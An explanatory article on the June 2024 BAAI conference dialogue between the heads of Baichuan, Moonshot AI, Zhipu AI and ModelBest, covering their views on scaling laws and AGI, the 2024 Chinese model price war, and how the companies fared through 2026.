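# The June 2024 BAAI Conference dialogue on artificial general intelligence among Chinese AI company heads

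## The conference, the speakers and the surviving record

On 14 June 2024, the heads of four Chinese start-ups discussed the path to artificial general intelligence on stage in Beijing. They were Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Dahai of ModelBest. All four companies built large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and were facing a wave of price cuts. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, hosted the discussion at its annual conference, one of the main events in Chinese AI.

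### Three terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The definition is loose, and the speakers did not all use the same one. BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun, prefers a series of levels, which Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, traces to the 2024 conference.

A large language model is a neural network, a program with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then adapt it to answer questions and carry out tasks.

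A scaling law is the observed regularity that a model's prediction error falls predictably as its size, training data and computing power grow. One common way to write it is

error ≈ E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. E is a floor that no amount of growth removes, and researchers fit the other constants to past training runs. Computing power comes in because the work of training grows roughly with N times D. Suppose a is 0.3. Then a model ten times larger has half the error in the second term, and the next halving takes another factor of ten. Progress is dependable on this picture, and it gets expensive very fast, which is one reason a talk about AGI among start-up founders turns so quickly to money. Note also that the formula is about error in predicting text. Whether a low enough error adds up to general intelligence is a further claim,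 and people who accept the formula can still disagree about that.

### The academy and its conference

The city of Beijing and China's science and technology ministry backed BAAI's founding in November 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Jiang (2024), in the South China Morning Post report *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country’s adoption*, credits the academy with the country's first large language model, Wudao 1, in 2021. The research firm China Policy, in *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023), dates Wudao 1 to 2020 and adds that it had more parameters than any other model of its day. Wudao mattered at least as much for its staff as for the model, since a number of its researchers went on to lead well-funded start-ups, as Jiang notes.

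Although BAAI is a non-profit, it has ties to the state. Premier Li Qiang visited it in March 2024. On 2 March the head of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, visited Baidu, BAAI, Baichuan and Zhipu, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China (2024). Two of the four companies in the June dialogue were among those visited.

The academy held its first conference in October 2019. China Policy records its nickname, the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after the television variety show that much of China watches at the lunar new year. The nickname refers to the guest list. In 2023 the guests included OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, as the technology site Synced (2023) reported, and a deputy minister and a deputy mayor gave speeches. Beijing's mayor attended in 2025, according to Beijing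 Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025). The academy also takes part in the international debate about AI risk. In March 2024 it helped host the Beijing meeting where Hinton and others called for limits that no AI system should cross, an event described in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

The 2024 conference took place on 14 and 15 June at an exhibition centre in Zhongguancun, a technology district in north-west Beijing, and had more than 200 speakers. Some of the audience had to stand in the aisles on the Friday morning, according to Global Times' *CEOs of China's AI startups hail rapid development in domestic market* (2024).

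BAAI, which hosted the dialogue, also built models and so had a stake in the technical questions. Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024), the fullest account of the programme, is mostly about BAAI's own work. The academy presented Tele-FLM-1T, a language model with a trillion parameters that it built with the state operator China Telecom. According to BAAI, this model and two smaller related ones took four months on 112 servers of Nvidia A800 chips, or 9% of the computing normally used in the industry. Other launches included Emu 3, a single model for text, images and video, and software that let robots pick up objects or find their way by camera alone.

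In a keynote, Wang Zhongyuan, the academy's president, praised language models for their understanding and reasoning. But he argued that adding vision and other senses to a language model would not be the final route to a machine that understands the physical world. He wanted one model trained on all types of data from the start.

The opening programme, as Synced lays it out, had these parts besides the academy's own presentations:

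- Aditya Ramesh, who led OpenAI's image and video teams, talked with Saining Xie of New York University about models that handle several media.
- Kai-Fu Lee, head of the start-up 01.AI, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University held a "Fireside Chat" about trends in general AI.
- Baidu's chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, gave a talk on large models as the dawn of general AI.
- The four company heads took part in a "Summit Dialogue" on the path to AGI.

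Around these ran specialist forums, one of them for the open-source community of LF AI & Data (2024), a software foundation.

### The speakers

Wang Xiaochuan, who had earlier run the Chinese search engine Sogou, founded Baichuan and was its chief executive. Baichuan trained general-purpose language models, and Wang wanted them to prove their value in medicine. After OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, he told an interviewer that large models needed clearly defined uses, such as a medical adviser. Yangfan Chuhai, a Chinese site for companies expanding abroad, carried the interview.

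Yang Zhilin, founder and chief executive of Moonshot AI, had a research background, with a first degree from Tsinghua and a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon. His company made Kimi, a chatbot that had become popular in China largely because it could read very long documents in one go.

Zhang Peng was chief executive of Zhipu AI, which built the GLM family of models and sold access to them, mostly to businesses. In *LLM price war sees cream rise to top*, a China Daily report, Cheng (2024) repeats the then-popular description of Zhipu as one of China's four new "AI tigers". Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who had led the Wudao project, founded Zhipu.

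Li Dahai, co-founder and chief executive of ModelBest, had been chief technology officer of the question-and-answer site Zhihu. ModelBest specialised in on-device models, which are small enough to run on a phone, a car or a computer without a data centre. Its MiniCPM models had only a few billion parameters. The company has since moved into cars with an in-cabin assistant that, according to Huanqiu, works without an internet connection. Because ModelBest sold small models, Li had a different stake from the other three. His company would do better if models could become more capable with fewer parameters than if the only way to make progress was to build bigger models in bigger data centres.

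Zhang Yaqin, the dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research and a former president of Baidu, was the senior figure in the wider programme. On 6 June, eight days before the conference, he set out his views in *人工智能发展的一些观点* (2024) ("Some views on the development of artificial intelligence"). He listed five directions for large models: handling many kinds of data at once, acting as agents that plan and use tools, running on devices such as phones and televisions, controlling vehicles and robots, and connecting with living bodies and brains. The third closely matches ModelBest's business. The document predates the conference, so it isn't a record of anything said on the 14th.

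These people already had connections to one another. Zhipu grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory, and ModelBest has a Tsinghua professor, Liu Zhiyuan, among its founders. Ma Weiying, chief scientist at Zhang Yaqin's institute, used to direct a BAAI research centre on health computing, according to Tsinghua AIR's newsletter. BAAI has also incubated start-ups in language models and robotics, according to an announcement that Barchart (2026) carried. The connections have continued since the conference. In January 2026 Tsinghua and Zhipu jointly ran a summit in Beijing where both Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin gave keynotes, which ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) covers.

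Because of these ties, the speakers shared enough background to argue about technical detail without stopping to explain it. But they also had little reason to embarrass one another or the host in front of a full hall.

### Who chaired the session

The evidence suggests that Zhang Yaqin did not chair the four-way dialogue, although he has been named as its chair. A Synced article lists him as a guest in the chat with Kai-Fu Lee, with Huang Tiejun as moderator. The article's list of five participants in the Summit Dialogue does not include him. It names Wang Zhongyuan of BAAI first, followed by the four company heads.

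Wang Zhongyuan probably moderated the session, since he was president of the host institute and the other four speakers were invited chief executives. But Synced names no moderator for it, though it does for the other session, and its statement that all five "engaged in an in-depth discussion" would also fit a panel of equals. Wang had just given a keynote presenting a technical thesis, so he could have taken a side in the discussion. Global Times and Cheng don't mention a chair. None of the three reports supports the claim that Zhang Yaqin chaired the session. The official programme or a recording would show who moderated.

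The mix-up is understandable because both conversations were about the road to general AI and featured well-known speakers at the same conference. Global Times runs remarks by Kai-Fu Lee in the same article as those of the start-up heads, without saying that Lee spoke in a different session. Zhang Yaqin's opinions should therefore be presented alongside the dialogue, not as part of it, with a date and place for each, since he was not leading the four company heads' discussion and none of them was responding to him.

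### What the reports preserve

None of the three English-language reports is a transcript. What they offer is one paragraph of summary and two handfuls of quotations.

Synced's summary names three topics: the technical direction of large models, the relation between open ecosystems and closed research, and business models. It quotes nobody from the session. The article reads like the academy's own press release and seems hurried, since it describes the conference as "successfully concluded" in one paragraph and "commenced today" in the next. It is therefore more useful for establishing who took part in which session than for reconstructing the discussion. It introduces the topics with "such as", so the speakers may also have discussed subjects it doesn't list, such as safety.

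The quotations come from two state-run newspapers. Global Times published first, just after midnight on 15 June, quoting Wang Xiaochuan, Yang Zhilin and Zhang Peng but not Li Dahai. Cheng's article in China Daily followed on 20 June and quotes all four. Both articles are almost entirely about the price war. Global Times says that industry leaders spoke that Friday about technological pathways, China's AI ecosystems and new business models, which is very close to Synced's list, but it prints only the speakers' commercial remarks. The two articles alone would therefore suggest that the dialogue was about pricing.

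Comparing two newspapers' reports of the dialogue gives a rough idea of how much is missing from the record. Their accounts of Wang Xiaochuan agree closely. Both report that he welcomed the price war because it would spread the use of large models and persuade other firms to stop training their own. Their accounts of Yang Zhilin and Zhang Peng do not overlap at all. Each paper printed remarks from both men that the other left out, so each man said a good deal more than either paper printed, even about prices, the one subject both papers focused on.

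A smaller doubt hangs over the quotations themselves. Neither newspaper names the Summit Dialogue. Global Times has Yang speaking to "the audience" and Zhang Peng "at the event", while it obtained at least one other remark, from a chief executive it leaves unnamed, by asking directly. China Daily says only that the executives spoke at the conference. Most of these lines very likely come from the dialogue, since the people and the topics match, but a comment in a corridor would look the same on the page. The English is presumably the newspapers' own translation as well, so not much should hang on an exact word. (Global Times calls Yang "Yang Zhiling"; Synced has "Zhiyilin Yang".)

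The coverage is also slanted. In the Global Times headline, the chief executives hail rapid domestic development, and Cheng opens by presenting the price war as a way to close the gap with American models. Both framings are consistent with the quotations that follow, but a reporter writing that story would have little reason to quote a founder who said that the technology might stall or that the company might not survive. The optimism of the printed remarks is therefore weak evidence of the mood on stage. The specific claims are more reliable, especially Wang Xiaochuan's, which two reporters recorded separately.

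## Whether larger language models lead to AGI

The newspapers quoted the four chief executives only on business, so this section takes their views on AGI from interviews and talks before and after the conference. The dates matter because OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, three months after the dialogue, and a founder who praised reinforcement learning after that release was taking less of a risk than one who had praised it earlier.

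### Yang Zhilin's case for scaling

Yang had made his case four months before the conference, in an interview with the Chinese publication Overseas Unicorn. ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* dates the interview to 21 February 2024. He argued that in seventy or eighty years of AI research, only making the ingredients of a model bigger had truly worked. "AI is fundamentally a pile of scaling laws," he said, as translated in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*.

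Yang also thought that predicting the next piece of text could lead all the way to AGI. Against the common objection that a machine working with probabilities can only guess, he argued that a good enough predictor is only as uncertain as the world is. A model asked in Chinese for the capital of China puts more than 99% of its probability on the first character of "Beijing". When asked for a novel, it spreads the probability over many possible next words.

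Yang held, however, that most designs are not worth scaling up. His example was BERT, a language model popular in 2019, which he said could not write an article however large researchers made it. He dismissed diffusion, the method behind many image generators, on similar grounds. He thought the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, worked well enough on text, and he expected its basic idea to last a long time.

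That left two open problems, representation and data. Just as a computer turns everything into 0s and 1s, Yang wanted a model that could take in anything in a common form. Transformers could handle a book or even a video, but not yet a large 3D scene or the whole contents of a hard drive. On data, he compared AI to a black box with a power cord and a data cord, and said the next generation would have to work with the data cord unplugged, by producing its own training material. This was already fairly easy in mathematics and programming, but nobody had a complete solution for general problems. He still expected that by 2025 or 2026 most of a model's computation would involve data it had produced itself, with perhaps ten times as much used to produce the data as to train on it.

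Yang gave nearly as much weight to context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. He said it had grown from five words in word2vec, an early system, to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word pieces) in 2024, and he thought that a context of a billion tokens would solve today's problems. Moonshot was selling this feature, which is a reason for some skepticism about the claim. A long context lets a model consult more material, but it's much less clear that it gives the model an ability it lacked, such as finding a difficult proof.

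The weak point in Yang's case is how broadly he uses the word "scaling". He treated artificial training data, user feedback, and networks that use only some of their parameters on each token as ways to get more out of some scaling law. That may well be right, but if every improvement counts as scaling, the claim that scaling is enough rules out very little. The narrower, testable claim is that a larger model trained on more human text will reach AGI without a different kind of training.

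### What Wang Xiaochuan and Zhang Peng thought was missing

Wang didn't accept the narrow version. In public talks before o1 came out, he had described large models as fast thinking, or "learning", and reinforcement learning as slow thinking, or "thinking". Chinese readers know the pairing of "learning" and "thinking" from the *Analects* of Confucius. He expected large models and reinforcement learning to merge into one system.

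Wang gave his reason in an interview soon after o1's release in September 2024. He said that a model that learns only from text is limited by what people have written, while one that acts and gets feedback from its surroundings can discover things that were not in the text. He called o1 an upgrade of the existing approach, so he still saw the language model as the foundation. He also predicted that coding would become a core ability of large models, because a system that can write programs can solve more kinds of problems and even use programs to improve its own thinking.

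Zhang Peng saw a different gap, in multimodality, which is the ability of models to handle images, sound and video as well as text. He said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 4 July 2024, three weeks after the Beijing dialogue, that the next breakthrough would come from multimodality, according to Wallstreetcn's *Zhang Peng, CEO of Zhipu AI* (2024). His view was close to the argument Wang Zhongyuan of BAAI had made in his keynote and to Yang's wish for a common form of representation, in that none of the three thought text alone would be enough.

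But when Fang Sanwen, who founded the investors' site Xueqiu, asked Zhang Peng whether computing power, data or algorithms held AI back most, Zhang replied that the answer changes over time. According to Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he recalled that many people once thought better algorithms could lead directly to AGI, and that as models grew, people began to worry about whether the internet held enough usable data. If he's right, a list of what AGI still needs mostly reflects the bottleneck at the time it was written.

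### Getting more from a small model

Li Dahai's printed remarks from the conference are about prices. The technical argument of his company, ModelBest, appears in slides by Miao of OpenBMB, the open-source community that publishes ModelBest's MiniCPM models. One slide has a line from Sam Altman of OpenAI saying that God decides the scaling laws and the technical staff determine the constants, and ModelBest's strategy was to work on those constants.

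The formula for a scaling law shows why that can be worthwhile. Halving the term A/Nᵃ by size alone requires a model about ten times larger, but a training recipe that halves A has the same effect without enlarging the model. ModelBest called the result a higher "knowledge density" and aimed to run a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a personal device before the end of 2024. According to Miao's slides, it did so almost four months early with MiniCPM 3.0, which has 4 billion parameters. OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-3.5, but its predecessor, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters.

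Researchers at Tsinghua University later measured the trend across 51 open-source models. They used "capability density", which is roughly the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score, divided by the number the actual model has. A model with 4 billion parameters that scores like a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. The highest density doubled about every 3.5 months, or roughly elevenfold a year. They also found that the price of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens at the end of 2022 to about 7.5 cents by August 2024, 1/266 of the earlier price.

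This has held up very well as a claim about efficiency, but it is less convincing as a route to AGI. The tests behind the slides are mostly exam-style, covering general knowledge, school mathematics and short programs. A small model can match an older one on those and still fall behind on long, unfamiliar work. The owner of a large data centre can also use the better methods. If a method halves A for a phone model and works equally well at a hundred times the size, the larger model keeps its lead. ModelBest's results show how soon an ability reaches a phone once somebody has it (a little under two years, in the case of GPT-3.5), but not whether anybody can reach the next ability without building something large first.

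### Zhang Yaqin's timetable and the example of the brain

None of the four executives gave a dated forecast of AGI as explicit as Zhang Yaqin's. In his paper of 6 June 2024, Zhang predicted AGI within 15 to 20 years, or between 2039 and 2044. He agreed with Yang about the basics, writing that the two core elements of large models are the scaling law and the practice of turning every kind of data into tokens. He expected large models to remain the industry's main direction for ten years.

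He also predicted that new technology might replace the transformer, diffusion and autoregression (producing output one piece at a time) within five years. The two forecasts are consistent if "large model" means any very large general-purpose network and the transformer is only the current way to build one.

Zhang expected an upheaval because present algorithms are inefficient and power-hungry compared with the human brain. He gave this argument in a single sentence, but a rough calculation illustrates it. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours over the twenty years it takes to become an adult's, with general intelligence. Training BAAI's Tele-FLM models took four months on 112 servers. With the usual eight chips to a server and 400 watts to a chip, the chips alone would have used about 1,050 megawatt-hours, or 300 times as much, and BAAI presented this as an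 unusually economical run. Since people have general intelligence, it can't require energy on the scale that today's methods consume, so some better method must exist. Zhang wanted new algorithms to bring a hundredfold gain in efficiency. His candidates included world models (systems that predict how their surroundings will change), agents, reinforcement learning, and combinations of probabilistic and deterministic methods.

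The comparison is somewhat unfair because it leaves out the energy used over the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped a child's brain. A trained model can also serve millions of people at once. The larger problem is that Zhang's argument shows only that a more efficient method is possible, not that researchers will find one by 2029 or that the inefficient method will fail to produce AGI in the meantime. An inefficient method can still work, as aircraft do despite using far more energy than birds.

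The hundredfold gain might also come without replacing the transformer. The Tsinghua researchers found that capability density, or ability per parameter, doubled every 3.5 months in models that were almost all transformers. If that pace continues, a hundredfold improvement will take about 23 months. Ability per parameter isn't the same as ability per watt, so this doesn't refute Zhang, but it weakens his argument that transformers need replacing because they are too inefficient.

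### What reinforcement learning settled

By the autumn of 2024, people in the field were openly asking whether language models had plateaued, and both sides cited o1 as their main evidence. Geopolitechs' *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups* reports that some saw o1 as the biggest leap since GPT-4, while others thought the progress was overstated.

In rough outline, developers using reinforcement learning for reasoning take a language model already trained on text and give it problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many attempts at each problem. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely, and the cycle repeats. Once trained, the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning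 before it answered.

The developers of the strongest models added a different kind of training instead of simply continuing with larger networks and more human text, which counts against the narrow version of the scaling view. Wang deserves credit for saying before o1 that they would need to do this. Zhang Yaqin deserves some credit too, since his list included reinforcement learning, although it became a new way to train language models and didn't replace the transformer.

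Yang's position holds up better than one might expect. A model that generates thousands of attempts and learns from the good ones does roughly what he described in a February 2024 interview, when he talked about unplugging the data cord. He also named the fields where it would work first. Late in 2024 he presented K0-math, a Moonshot model for mathematical reasoning, and maintained that the scaling law still held but that the thing to scale had changed, according to KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*. The February interview is a fairly good defence against the criticism that he was revising his claim to fit events, because it was public seven months before o1.

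Scale in the old sense also still matters, because reinforcement learning needs a starting model that is already good enough to succeed sometimes, and developers get one by training on huge amounts of text. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each problem. If it succeeds one time in ten, about six attempts earn a reward, and training can reinforce them. If it succeeds one time in a million, almost every batch earns no reward and the model learns nothing. So Wang and Yang disagreed less than their slogans suggest, since both wanted to build on a large language model and have it learn from something other than human writing.

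The remaining dispute is about cost. At the Beijing summit in January 2026, Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned that the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed, and Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* links his warning to diminishing returns from scaling. Anyone who accepts the formula would expect these. Even if returns shrank for years, scaling could still be worth the money if each small drop in error brought abilities that people would pay for. A Chinese company with fewer advanced chips would be priced out of the next step sooner than an American one, and might sincerely report that scaling was running out.

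### What counts as AGI, and when

The evidence can't settle the argument over definitions, but it can show how much of the argument over dates is really about definitions.

Zhang Yaqin defines AGI as a machine that passes what he calls a new Turing test. In the original test, a judge exchanges text with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it's a person or a machine. Zhang's version has three stages. He expects AI to pass the first, which is understanding and generating language, images, sound and video, within five years. He expects it to pass in the physical world, in robots and vehicles, within ten years, and in "biological intelligence" within twenty. This last stage covers brain-computer interfaces, drug development and models connected to living bodies.

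He gives the test a number only for driving, where a driverless car must be at least ten times safer than a human driver and also drive as naturally as an experienced one. He expected cars to reach that level in one large city with complex traffic in 2025, and 10% of new cars to have this kind of self-driving ability by 2030. Driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in San Francisco and Wuhan by 2025, so his first date was at least roughly right, though this doesn't show that the taxis met both parts of his standard.

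Yang gave no formal definition of AGI in February 2024, but a remark he made about prices at the BAAI conference could serve as a practical measure. Cheng reported that Yang estimated AI did perhaps 1% of the work in a typical workflow and looked ahead to the day when it would do more than people do. This measure could lag far behind AI's ability, because firms take time to reorganise. In an essay on the industry, Tsinghua AIR, Zhang Yaqin's institute, instead ties progress towards AGI to common sense. Earlier AI lacked it, so every task needed its own model. As AI gains common sense, it moves towards AGI, and it may come to exceed any individual because it draws on what all of humanity has learned. On this account, AI becomes general gradually, with no single date on which AGI arrives.

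These differences change the dates a great deal. Zhang's forecast of 2039 to 2044 is less sceptical than it sounds, because the last five to ten years are for the biological stage alone. He gave the middle of 2029 as the deadline for the stage that covers what a language model does on a computer. Someone who uses "AGI" for a system that can do most office and research work could accept his whole timetable and announce AGI a decade or more before he would.

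The best available measurements relevant to that first stage are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026 by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR works out how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. METR puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. It also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation, and that they were improving on work that is hard to score.

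If that pace continued, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028, some months before Zhang's deadline for the first stage. This calculation is crude because it assumes that a trend measured mostly on software will hold for six more doublings. An employer also can't leave a model unsupervised if it succeeds only half the time. Even so, anyone who thought in 2024 that language models were about to stall has been wrong so far, and for software work, Zhang's five-year estimate now looks reasonable or even slightly slow.

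METR's figures don't show which change caused the improvement. Larger models, more reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better tools all arrived together, and nobody has run the expensive experiment of scaling one while holding the others fixed. The figures therefore support Yang's broad claim and Wang's addition to it about equally. They are even weaker evidence about Zhang's other two stages, because most of METR's tasks are software and a model can pass them all without handling a physical object. If robotics or biology advanced slowly for a decade, Zhang's forecast of 2039 to 2044 would still be plausible, however well models wrote code.

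## Price cuts and how the companies expected to survive

In May 2024, a month before the dialogue, the price of some Chinese language models fell by more than 90% within days. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up backed by a hedge fund, moved first, offering its V2 model in early May at 1 yuan per million input tokens. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, escalated this into a price war on 15 May, when it announced a price for its best model, Doubao Pro, that it said was 99% below the industry average. *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) describes how quickly the other large companies followed, and *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* (Zheng, 2024) covers Tencent's cuts.

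| Date | Company | New price |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | ByteDance | Doubao Pro at 0.8 yuan per million tokens |
| 21 May | Alibaba | Qwen-Long input from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan per million tokens |
| 21 May | Baidu | Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite free to businesses |
| 22 May | Tencent | Hunyuan-Lite free, Hunyuan-Standard down almost 88% for input and 50% for output |
| 22 May | iFlytek | Spark input at 21 yuan per million tokens |

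### What the cuts did to a bill

Businesses that build on a model usually pay by the token, a fragment of text. A thousand tokens are about 750 English words. The seller charges for the tokens the customer sends, including any attached documents, and for the tokens the model writes back, often at different rates.

*LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* (KrASIA, 2024) reports that Alibaba cut the input price of Qwen-Long from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan per million tokens, a 97.5% reduction that Alibaba rounded down to 97%. If the output price had stayed the same, a customer who had been paying 800 yuan for input and 200 yuan for output would have paid 20 yuan for input and 200 yuan for output after the cut. A customer whose model reads long contracts and answers in a sentence therefore saved far more than one whose model writes long reports.

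After its price cut, Alibaba had to sell forty times as many input tokens to take in the same money. It could wait for sales to grow because it also rents out computing power and storage. Wang Fei and Wang Yuxia of CCID, a state think tank, point out in *人工智能大模型“价格战”的原因及影响分析* (2024) ("Causes and effects of the AI large-model price war") that Baidu gave models away while still charging for deploying and adapting them. The free models were mostly small. In their view, a start-up without a cloud business could either match the cuts and run out of money or keep its prices and lose its customers.

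On 5 June, nine days before the dialogue, Zhipu announced its second price cut in a month, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI announces second price cut in a month* (2024). Its GLM-4 model still cost 100 yuan per million tokens, 200 times Alibaba's new input price for Qwen-Long.

### What the four chief executives expected

The fullest account of their remarks is in China Electronics News's *大模型降价引发行业热议* ("Large-model price cuts stir debate in the industry", 2024), which places all four at the conference's opening session on 14 June. All four said the cuts would help spread AI in China, but they differed over how model companies would make money afterwards.

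Zhang Peng of Zhipu hoped people would come to treat models as infrastructure like water and electricity, always available and so cheap that nobody would calculate the cost before each use. He expected this to give model companies more room to grow, but warned that a company could sell below cost only for a short time. According to Global Times, he said that Zhipu's own cuts came from better technology and were "not just a simple price war". In Shanghai on 4 July, he said more bluntly that the price war did not follow normal business logic and would not last, Wallstreetcn reported.

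The comparison with utilities is less comforting for Zhipu than Zhang made it sound. A water company can survive on a cheap product because its customers have no other supplier, whereas Zhipu's customers could turn to Alibaba, Baidu or ByteDance.

Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan expected fewer firms to train their own models once they could buy a good one for almost nothing. He said many had trained models only because they feared falling behind, when they were really users of models, not developers. His reasoning is sensible for a bank or a retailer. It also applies to a start-up whose general-purpose model is no better than the one Alibaba sells for half a yuan, though Wang does not make that point in the Chinese or English reports.

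Li Dahai of ModelBest thought the cuts were partly marketing, but he expected prices to end up lower than they were in June 2024, with the companies making a profit. He called this the healthy way for them to survive. Cheng's English version leaves out the profit, so Li seems to be calling low prices healthy in themselves.

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot said his company didn't "blindly get involved in price wars". He argued that, over a long enough period, competition would come back to value. Once AI did more than half of the work, up from the 1% he estimated it did then, model companies would no longer need to compete on the price of tokens sold to businesses. They might instead take a share of the final result, based on the value the model produced.

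### Would doing more of the work protect prices?

Yang's argument is the most ambitious of the four, and a small example helps to test it. Take a job that costs an employer 10,000 yuan a month. If AI does 1% of it, the AI's part is worth about 100 yuan. Suppose model A does that part properly 90% of the time and model B 80% of the time. The better model is worth an extra 10 yuan a month, so the employer has little reason to pay much more for it. If AI does 60% of the job, its part is worth 6,000 yuan, and the same ten-point difference is worth 600. As a rule:

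highest price for A = price of B + (A's success rate − B's success rate) × value of the work that AI does

So Yang was right that doing a larger share of the work can protect prices. The effect may be bigger than in the example, because a mistake in the middle of a long task can spoil everything after it. A business that has built its procedures around one model is also somewhat reluctant to test another.

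But the argument fails if A and B succeed equally often, because the last term in the formula is then zero, however much of the work AI does. The two sellers undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of running the model, and the employer keeps nearly all the savings. Wang Fei and Wang Yuxia thought this was already happening in 2024. Several models had reached similar ability after GPT-4, with no clear leader, and companies that couldn't win on technology cut prices because they had little else to offer.

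Charging a share of the result doesn't avoid price competition. If Moonshot asks for 10% of what its model earns for a client, an equally good rival can ask for 5%. Yang's argument therefore holds only if a company's model stays better than the cheap alternatives, or at least if those alternatives are in short supply. The client and the seller would also have to agree on how much the model contributed to a sale or a finished program, which is much harder than counting tokens.

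### DeepSeek and the retreat from general models

For about a year after the dialogue, staying ahead looked very difficult. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek published the model's parameters, or weights, so anybody with enough computers could run it. Moonshot released a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day, but it received far less attention. Start-ups now had to explain why customers should pay for their models when a strong one was free to download. Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI stopped training the largest models and began selling services built on DeepSeek's.

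Baichuan also narrowed its business, and has survived by leaving the competition that Wang Xiaochuan welcomed in June 2024. In a letter to staff in April 2025, Wang admitted that the company had tried to do too many things and said it would concentrate on medicine, the use he had favoured from the start. It released a medical model, Baichuan-M2, that August and a successor, M3, in January 2026. Medicine suits a small company better than general chat does, because a hospital cares a lot about the difference between 80% and 90%, and the big cloud companies can't make up that difference by cutting prices. But the market is slow because it is regulated and buyers are cautious.

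ModelBest was less exposed to the price cuts because its models can run on a phone or in a car, where the owner's chip does the computing and ModelBest doesn't pay for a server each time somebody asks a question. Its in-car assistant also keeps working in a tunnel, where a free cloud model loses its connection. However, carmakers are large buyers who bargain hard, and other developers also give small models away. It is hard to tell whether Baichuan or ModelBest has found the healthy profits that Li described, because there is much less public evidence about their finances than about Zhipu's and Moonshot's.

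### Zhipu's listing and higher prices

Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.AI, listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 at HK$116.20 a share. The shares reached HK$2,980 on 26 June, then fell by about three-quarters to close at HK$740 on 17 September, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). That was still more than six times the listing price.

The listing also requires Zhipu to publish accounts. In 2025 it still earned most of its money by installing models on customers' own computers. In the first half of 2026, its online platform, where customers pay for use, brought in 825 million of its 954 million yuan in sales. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) reports that the average price on this service more than doubled. Its gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of serving customers,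 rose from slightly below zero a year earlier to 25%.

Zhipu also said that its cost per token of running a model had fallen by 80% since the start of the year. These figures don't fit together if customers were buying the same thing throughout. A service that broke even at a price of 100 yuan, then doubled its price and cut its costs by 80%, would have a margin of 90%. The most likely explanation is that customers moved to newer and larger models that cost more to run, so the average doubled partly because they were buying something different. That would support Yang's argument, since businesses would have chosen to pay more for a more capable model when cheaper ones were available.

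After Zhipu launched GLM-5 in February 2026, demand also nearly used up its computing power, and it stopped selling its subscription for programmers for a time. A seller that has to turn customers away has no reason to cut prices, whatever share of the work its model does. In September, Zhipu's management told investors that computing power was no longer a major limit on short-term growth, so some of this protection may be temporary.

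None of this has made Zhipu profitable. 钛媒体's *智谱：上半年收入9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026) gives a gross profit of 252 million yuan for the half-year and an adjusted loss of 1.96 billion. Research and development cost 2.1 billion, more than eight times the gross profit. Gross profit also grew more slowly than sales, which implies that Zhipu's overall gross margin fell from about 50% to 26% as it shifted from selling installations to charging by use. Zhipu's revenue now covers the cost of serving its customers, but it
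 still depends on investors to fund the development of its next model.

### Moonshot's recovery

Moonshot was valued at $3 billion in May 2024, just before the dialogue, and at only $4.3 billion at the end of 2025. Its valuation then rose more than elevenfold in about nine months. 金融界's *月之暗面冲刺港股，智谱、MiniMax深度回调，大模型的“稀缺性溢价”还能撑多久？* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company had completed its last private round at about $50 billion and planned to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027. In December 2025, Yang had told staff that he was in no hurry to list because he could raise more money from private investors than from the stock market, according to 李宇彤's *Kimi估值飙升至300亿美元，半年猛增6倍* (2026).

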